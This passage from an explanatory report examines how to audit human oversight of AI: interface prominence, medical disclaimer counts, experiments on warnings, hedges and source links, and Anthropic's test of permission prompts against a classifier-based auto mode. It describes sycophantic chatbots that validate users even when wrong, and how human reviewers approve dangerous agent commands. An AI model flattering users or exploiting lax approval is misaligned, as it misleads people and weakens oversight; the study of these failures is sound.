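The same measurements show whether a design favours one answer. For the buried hiring screen, the comparison might look like this:

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 2 |
| Scrolling | None | One screen |
| First thing to press | "Confirm", 240 × 48 pixels | "More", 32 × 14 pixels |
| Contrast of its label | 10.9:1 (white on dark blue) | 3.3:1 (grey on white) |
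| Keyboard | Enter | No shortcut |
| Does the label describe the result? | Partly | No |

"Confirm" covers about 26 times the area of "More". Comparing only the number of clicks, one to confirm and two to refuse, would make the design look much fairer than it is. An auditor should also count anything else that only one choice requires, such as a compulsory explanation, a waiting period or an "Are you sure?" dialogue. The comparison should include any later work that refusing creates, such as scoring the applicant by hand.

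Equal effort is a sensible starting point for the hiring product, where either mistake harms someone. It would make little sense for an AI agent that asks for permission to erase a backup. Refusing causes a short delay, while accepting may be irreversible, so the designer has good reason to make accepting slower. The auditor should therefore check whether the easier answer is also the safer one. The measurements describe only the pressure the design puts on people, and finding out how many give in to it requires an experiment.

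### Checking one inspector against another

Two inspectors should get the same click count, and if they don't, one has made a mistake or found another route. Judgements such as "this notice is buried" are less certain, so the usual check is to have two people rate the same screens separately and calculate *Cohen's kappa*, which measures their agreement beyond chance.

Suppose two inspectors each sort 100 screens into "buried" and "not buried". Anna marks 70 as buried and Ben marks 75. They agree on 85 screens: 65 that both call buried and 20 that neither does. Some of this agreement would occur even if they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random. Both would say "buried" for 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%, of the screens and "not buried" for 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and:

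kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The inspectors reached 62.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A common scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so 0.625 is just inside the "substantial" range. The 15 disputed screens are often more useful than the score. For example, if Anna and Ben disagree mainly about notices that appear after scrolling, their definition of "buried" needs a rule about scrolling.

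When ratings have an order, inspectors can use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) used one in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* to test whether an AI model could do the rating. Two doctors and GPT-4o scored 240 chatbot answers on a five-point scale of medical caution. The doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.583 to 0.756, depending on which chatbot had written the answers, and GPT-4o's average agreement with them ranged from 0.415 to 0.707. This level of agreement makes automated rating usable for large samples, with people checking a subset. But two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for instance because neither opened the phone app.

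### Small print and unreachable buttons

*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) applied this kind of visual coding to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using each product's earliest public interface and its March 2025 interface. Three researchers coded the screens independently, with a reported kappa of 0.82. In every interface, disclaimers and statements of limitations had smaller text, lower contrast and more peripheral positions than statements about what the product could do.

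The analysis also found that disclaimers had shrunk over time. In 2022, ChatGPT's opening screen had a column headed "Limitations", which covered errors, bias and gaps in its knowledge. In 2025, Grok had one small line under the text box with a warning that it could make mistakes and a request to verify its outputs. These examples come from different companies' products, so they can't show on their own how much either product changed.

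Kereopa-Yorke concludes that companies systematically put building trust ahead of setting realistic expectations. The screens are consistent with that, but motives can't be inferred from them. A designer might have shortened the notice because nobody read the column. Kereopa-Yorke also claims that the typing animation in these products starts only once the whole answer is ready, which is doubtful, since chatbots commonly display text as the model generates it. The comparison of size and position is better supported because any reader can check it against a screenshot. Contrast ratios and font sizes would strengthen it further.

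A mechanism can also be prominent to most users but unavailable to some. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025) examined 106 chatbots with three automated tools (Google Lighthouse, PageSpeed Insights and SiteImprove) and with Microsoft Accessibility Insights, which also guides manual checks. The study started with 322 chatbots from academic papers, industry directories and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking", and dropped those that no longer worked or existed only on phones.

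Over 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility problem. Many problems involved missing or incorrect labels in the page's code, which screen readers use to describe buttons and text to blind users. The paper's abstract gives 45% as the share of chatbots with these labeling problems, but its results section gives almost 45% as their share of all problems found.

Some of the faults the study found would disable oversight, though oversight was not its subject. They included dialogues that assistive software could not use, a broken keyboard navigation order, and no visible sign of which control was selected. An approval prompt is usually a dialogue with two buttons. If a keyboard user can reach "Allow" but not "Refuse", that user has no practical way to refuse, and a sighted inspector using a mouse would not notice the problem.

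The chatbots averaged 87.4 out of 100 for accessibility on Lighthouse and 87.8 on PageSpeed Insights, even though four in five had a critical fault. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an overall score as proof that a control works. The two tools' accessibility scores correlated strongly (r = 0.861), but this is weak corroboration because PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse. Their performance scores, which depend on loading speed, correlated much less strongly (r = 0.436). The sample favours well-known chatbots and doesn't cover phone apps.

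### Counting medical disclaimers

Some disclaimers are part of the answer itself, so inspectors have to sample many answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to every suitable model through its API. They then searched the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

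The share of answers to written questions that included such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The years are when the models came out, and the researchers ran all the tests in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and the 2024 average combines very different rates, such as 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Disclaimers clearly became less common in OpenAI's and Google's models, but the exact rate of decline depends on which models the sample contains.

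The headline figure for images is less certain than the one for written questions. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average across the four models and three image types is about 10%. The same method reproduces their 0.97% for written questions, so the 1.05% may leave Gemini out.

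How a study defines a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, reasoning that it does not disclose the model's own limitations, but Reis and colleagues did. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, again through APIs, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, which both studies tested, never stated its limitations in the earlier one, but 89% of its answers in the later one contained an explicit or urgent referral to a doctor.

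Both results can be true. Reis and colleagues recorded only the most cautious element in each answer, so an answer that included "see a doctor today" got the same score whether or not it also disclosed that a machine had written it. The questions also differed, and patients describing undiagnosed symptoms give a model more reason to recommend an appointment than a typical web search does. Citing the 97% as proof of disclaimers would misuse it, as would citing the 0.97% as proof that chatbots no longer tell people to see a doctor.

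Other recent counts vary as widely. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of text answers had a health disclaimer, but only 28% of answers about images did. For ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rates were 100% for text and zero for images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues, using a close definition, had found almost none in GPT-4o's late-2024 answers about mammograms. No single percentage describes medical disclaimers in AI, so a count is informative only alongside its definition, prompts and access route.

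Counting disclaimers through an API also misses anything that a company displays around the answer, so neither study would count the small line under Grok's text box. A user of the chat window might see a standing disclaimer on the page but none in the answer, so an auditor should report the two separately.

More disclaimers do not necessarily mean better oversight. Sharma and colleagues found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy on images tended to include fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). They argue that even an accurate model cannot replace professional advice, though a company could argue that a more reliable model needs fewer disclaimers. They want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case, which the models they tested did unevenly. Disclaimers were more common with high-risk images than with low-risk ones, but rarer for questions about emergencies (4.8%) than for those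 about mental health (12.6%). *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports a test with invented eye emergencies. It found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so a user could not have relied on the disclaimer to tell which answers to doubt.

### Findings with a date on them

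Inspection results go out of date quickly. After the Guardian's report on health disclaimers, BriefTea's short news brief *Google now auto-expands AI answers, pushing links down* reported that Google had begun to open some AI Overviews in full automatically. If a medical summary opened this way, readers would no longer have to click to reach the disclaimer, though they would still have to scroll to the end. *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards* (Schwartz, November 2026) reported that the source cards beside the summaries, previously faded, were now fully visible without a click. An auditor who had measured access to sources a month earlier might have to measure it again.

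Each finding therefore needs a date, the version of the app and model, the account type, the device, the language and the relevant settings, with screenshots or a recording. The study by Wang and colleagues is a useful model for keeping these conditions constant. They created new accounts on the same plan for each company, turned off memory and personalisation, opened a fresh browser for each trial and submitted matching prompts within seconds. They also ran every prompt five times, because one answer may not be typical. A product audit should add an account with ordinary settings and some history, since most users don't start from a clean browser and may have dismissed a notice for good months ago.

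Repeating a check also helps to distinguish a design decision from a bug. Schwartz suspected that the missing desktop label was a bug, like an earlier disappearance, and asked Google about it. An auditor who finds something missing should check again on another account and another day, and ask the company, before reporting that the company removed it on purpose.

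## Experiments on warnings and disclaimers

An inspector can confirm that a notice appears at the right moment, in legible type, next to the relevant button. Testing whether the notice affects users requires an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who sees it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other way, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the notice is the likely cause.

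A notice can have several effects, and many studies don't clearly distinguish them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. It separates *scepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it against another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect the decision). It also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding.

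In the hiring product, one of these outcomes can occur without the others. A recruiter who reads the low-audio warning may think less of the software but still reject the applicant. Another may play the recording and miss the garbled passage. A third may reach the right result by luck, keeping the applicant without playing the recording.

All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Most of this research can therefore show whether people followed fewer wrong answers, but not how they came to do so.

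### A label that lowered trust and changed little else

The largest of these experiments concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had been through a dispute over something like excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

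Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. It stayed there throughout the conversation. One group saw no banner, and the other three saw these:

- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy:** a statement that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact:** the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that such behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

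Afterwards, the 2,610 participants in the final sample rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the dispute, and how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". The researchers had registered their predictions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results.

The table gives the differences from the group without a banner as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

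| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | – | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | – | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its answers | – | – | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | – | – | – |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
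| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly. The sycophancy warning's effect on moral trust was *d* = 0.18, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would have lower moral trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to make amends.

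"Did not reliably change" is a weaker claim than "did not change". Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would count a result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if its confidence interval excluded anything larger in the helpful direction. For people's belief that they had been right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to 0.19 and 0.20 in that direction, so neither meets this standard. The sycophancy warning's interval for repairing the conflict reaches 0.17, so it doesn't meet the standard either. The impact warning's interval stops at 0.09, which is good evidence that it did little for people's willingness to make amends. The paper's title is a little too definite given these results.

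The experiment has other limits. Participants rated whether an apology was a good idea, but the experiment didn't measure whether they apologised. Nobody established who was in the wrong, so a participant who stayed confident may have been right. Earlier experiments had found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts, but this one had no group with a less flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much of that harm a label removes.

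Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects what people consciously think of the chatbot, while flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that no banner reduced. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. The study tested neither explanation, though the first is consistent with the ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of political discussions in which labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot caused.

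The basic banner closely resembles the notice that California's SB 243 can require of companion chatbots. The banner changed nothing the experiment measured, so a company can't cite the notice as protection against bad advice. The notice may still serve its intended purpose of stopping people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, which the experiment did not measure.

### Making the disclaimer more prominent

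Ordinary disclaimers may fail because people don't notice them. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer about possible errors more visually prominent. Users took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work, which the researchers interpret as better monitoring of their own thinking.

Prominence apparently affected behaviour, which is encouraging evidence about an early step in the chain from notice to action. But slower users don't necessarily catch more errors. They may have spent some of the extra time reading the disclaimer, or rereading a wrong answer and finding it just as convincing.

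Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, studied decisions directly by giving 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis, and could then switch. The researchers assigned half the students to see a prominent warning with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

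The trial found no sign that the warning had an effect, but it did not rule out a fairly large one. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval means the rate with a warning could be anywhere from about 8% to about 32%.

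The students were also reluctant to take the advice to begin with. They gave it about half the average weight that people gave advice in an earlier meta-analysis, so the warning could not make them much more cautious. Kıyak and colleagues call this a behavioural floor. A warning might have more effect on people who would otherwise accept nearly everything.

The trial is also limited as evidence about oversight because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so neither switching nor refusing to switch was clearly right. It measured how much advice students took, not how many errors they caught. The warning may have affected their reasoning. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

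Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, although such warnings are among the easiest for organisations to deploy. In one experiment they reviewed, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but left them just as open to particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation, the same split found in the sycophancy study. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only a few tests of general warnings, mostly in settings only loosely similar to a company's chatbot.

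### Reminding people to verify

One general disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In this study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common in the logic questions.

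One group saw the same reminder with every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw advice with the words the model was unsure of highlighted in red or pink. A third received an argument without an explicit answer and had to work out which answer it supported. The control group saw ordinary advice.

A good intervention should make people reject bad advice without also making them reject good advice. Bo and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated:

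appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the control group followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, giving a ratio of 1.17. With the reminder, these shares were 71% and 44%, and the ratio rose to 1.62.

The other two designs did almost as well at reducing the use of bad advice, which fell to 38% with highlighting and 37% with the implicit answer. But people also followed less of the good advice, 52% and 58% respectively. Neither these drops in the use of good advice nor the improvements in the ratio were statistically significant. A company that reported only the drop in overreliance could present a design that merely discourages people from following the AI's advice as one that helps them judge it.

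The evidence for the reminder is still modest. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so a result like this could easily be luck. On the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more critical than someone who asks a chatbot first. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could check the advice only by thinking again.

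That may explain why a reminder could help with a logic puzzle but not with a photograph of chickpeas. A person can reread an argument and find the flaw, but has little to recheck in a guess about hidden beans. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that results from one task may not carry over to another.

### Stating uncertainty about a particular answer

A disclaimer applies equally to every answer, but an AI system can instead express doubt about a particular one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These were adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

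One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". A third group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but…". The last group had no access to the AI.

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these were not statistically significant. On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 33.0% without hedges, 47.8% with first-person hedges, and 64.7% among people who had no AI, so first-person hedges recovered only part of the accuracy lost with the AI.

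These results differ from those for the sycophancy labels. Participants' general beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness barely changed, but they had less confidence in its answers and followed fewer wrong ones. Those who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system in future. An auditor who asked only how trustworthy the system seemed would have missed the improvement in participants' accuracy.

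The experiment assigned hedges at random, so right answers were as likely to have one as wrong answers. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but a product that hedged at random could make its users worse off. An exploratory analysis of the impersonal hedges shows how. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. When it was right, accuracy was 11.7 points lower. If a share *q* of the hedged answers is wrong, the net change in accuracy is:

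15.2*q* − 11.7(1 − *q*)

The hedge gains users about 1.8 points when half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, but loses them about 9 when one in ten is wrong. It breaks even when about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. These figures are rough and come from one set of questions, and users might react differently once they learned how often the hedges were justified. It should still be true that a fairly accurate system has to save its expressions of doubt for the answers most likely to be wrong.

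Later work supports matching the wording to the evidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which explanations that more closely reflected the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate users thought the model was and how accurate it was.

### Giving people something to check

Telling people to doubt an answer doesn't help much if they have no easy way to check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links to sources, which make checking easier, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

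| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The top row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction, which matters because chatbots usually give explanations without being asked.

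Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of quality. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but the same habit would be dangerous with a product that invents its references.

Opening a source didn't always keep people from accepting a wrong answer either. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time and went along with the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but opened none answered correctly 24.2% of the time. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may account for some of the difference. Anyone who used click records to measure checking would have counted every participant who opened a source, including those who went along with the wrong answer.

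Contradictions within an explanation also seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Theta's explanation for one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. Still, the result suggests that software could find and highlight such contradictions as an alternative to a standing disclaimer.

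### When people describe their own checking

Asking participants whether a notice influenced them is easier than tracking their decisions, but it can give misleading results. Suppose people who saw a disclaimer rate its influence on them at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and a control group that saw no disclaimer answers the same question with an average of 3. Most of the 3.5 can't have come from the disclaimer, so that rating alone is weak evidence that the disclaimer had an effect.

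Self-reports of checking have a similar weakness. In the medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants in the AI groups said they had based between 64% and 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but tracking data showed that they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. The gap may not all be exaggeration, since one participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer, and they may have counted that as reading the source.

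Watching people closely may also change how they behave. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. The rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The two set-ups differed in several ways, but someone sitting with a researcher has an obvious reason to look diligent. An auditor who watches three recruiters use the hiring product for an hour will probably see more checking than usual.

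### What repetition does

Most of these experiments show people a notice for the first time and finish within half an hour, whereas real users may see the same notice every working day. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder might lose its effect as people learn to ignore it. The best experiments on this problem come from computer security and predate the current generation of AI products.

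In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined a five-day laboratory study with a three-week field experiment, because a brain scan can't show whether someone will install malicious software. In the laboratory, attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered overnight. In the field, people saw warnings about permissions as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the standard warnings less and less over the three weeks, while their response to warnings that changed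 appearance declined much more slowly.

The overnight recovery suggests that the spacing of warnings matters as well as their total number. A recruiter who sees the low-audio warning twice a day is more likely to keep noticing it than one who sees it forty times in a morning. Changing a warning's colour or layout may hold the recruiter's attention for a while longer, but it adds no new information. If most of the warnings are false, the recruiter has good reason to ignore them however they look. Showing fewer unnecessary warnings addresses both the repetition and the false alarms.

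The European Commission's concern about "banner blindness" therefore has experimental support. But the security studies don't establish how many reminders a chatbot can safely show, because their warnings interrupted a task and concerned a specific danger. A chatbot's disclaimer usually appears under the text box, where people may never have paid it much attention.

### Looking without recognising the danger

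Even a person who stays attentive can fail to act, as Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a set of Volvo test-track experiments. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

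Some drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it, and reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers attribute this to expectation, saying that after half an hour of faultless automated driving, people saw the obstacle but did not realise that they had to act themselves.

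The 28% is not an estimate of how often supervised cars crash on public roads. Some drivers may have assumed that the researchers would not let them get hurt on a test track, and a garbage bag is less alarming than a car. The experiments do show, however, that eye-tracking can't prove effective oversight. For example, a recruiter may look at a garbled transcript for ten seconds and still assume that the software would have flagged it if it mattered.

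They also show a weakness in reminders such as "Stay alert" or "Check important info". These messages can direct attention to the right place, but the driver also needed to know that the car would not brake in that situation.

### When a warning helps

Messages look more promising when they address a particular answer or a known weakness and appear while the person can still act on them. Hedges on individual answers reduced overreliance, and so did links that let people check for themselves. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which users read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped them find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in all three types of task the study covered.

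For the hiring product, compare two messages:

- "AI-generated scores may contain errors. Please review carefully."
- "The sound cut out at 3:10. The transcript may be missing two answers." A button beside it starts the recording at 3:10.

The first could appear on every case, and a recruiter would soon stop reading it. The second appears only when the software has detected a fault, before the recruiter makes a decision, and it names the likely error so that the recruiter can check it in seconds. There are good reasons to expect the second to work better, but the evidence for its features comes from separate experiments, none of which tested them all together. Blanchard and colleagues also note that no study they reviewed compared how carefully people check different kinds of content, such as medical advice and restaurant tips.

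An employer could test the two messages by randomly assigning recruiters to see one of them or neither. The useful measurements are how often recruiters play the recording, how many unfair rejections they let through and how many sound ones they overturn. A common rule of thumb calls for about 16/*d*² people per group, or roughly 711 for an effect size *d* of 0.15. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per group. With 40 recruiters per group, the employer could reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 or larger, so failing to detect an effect would not prove that the warning was useless.

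The software can only warn about faults it detects, so recruiters may take the absence of a specific warning to mean that a score is safe. The medical-question experiment is somewhat reassuring, because it found no consistent rise in trust when a hedge was absent. Participants agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers in the group with first-person hedges and 84.7% in the group with impersonal ones, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. But those hedges were random, so participants had no reason to read anything into their absence. If warnings are usually right, recruiters might learn to stop checking when none appears, so the test should include some faulty transcripts that the software fails to flag.

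## Experiments on approval prompts and required review

Approval prompts and required review steps are hard to miss because they stop the work until someone responds. But the software treats a considered "Allow" the same as a reflexive one. A planted-error test is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers refuse what they should.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast empirical tests with cheaper checklists, which might cover whether a stop button exists or whether overseers have had training. They worry that without testable standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. They suggest running an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive, but acknowledge that such tests require specialists and that results from one workplace may not hold in another.

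### How a planted-error test works

The tester starts by choosing several errors that resemble the system's real ones and have an undisputed right answer. A test with only one error could greatly understate or overstate how well people catch errors, because some are much harder to catch than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could inspect the code, run it and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

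The tester should insert errors rarely, because a reviewer who has just seen one may look harder for the next. In the same experiment, two other tasks had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, a test that places errors close together will probably overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work.

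The tester can tell reviewers that they are taking part in an evaluation, but shouldn't tell them which behaviour is being measured, or they will pay special attention to it. For example, an employer could tell recruiters that test cases will appear from time to time over the next year. This is fairer than saying nothing and doesn't reveal which cases are tests.

The tester must also make sure that a missed error does no damage. In the hiring product, the planted cases could be invented applicants whose rejection letters are never delivered. With an AI agent, the tester can change the text of the approval prompt and keep the underlying action harmless.

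Finally, the tester calculates the detection and false-alarm rates. The tester should set the rules for counting detections and false alarms beforehand. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, counted a defect as caught only if the participant resolved it, so a defect that was noticed but not fixed counted as a miss.

A test that plants only one error per session yields one observation each time, so a precise result takes many sessions or many reviewers.

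### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, can run commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission. Anthropic used many reviewers to test how well people handle these requests, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

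Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a *classifier*, an automated system that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checks the commands. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

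| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can choose another setting. An update dated 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. The company says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

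### What follows from the trial

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions let its agents work for longer. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers were also working outside their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so it is hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

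The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. But Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The content of the prompts may also have been part of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code by default shows the raw text of a command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. Even technical users may struggle with a request to run "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), because it looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

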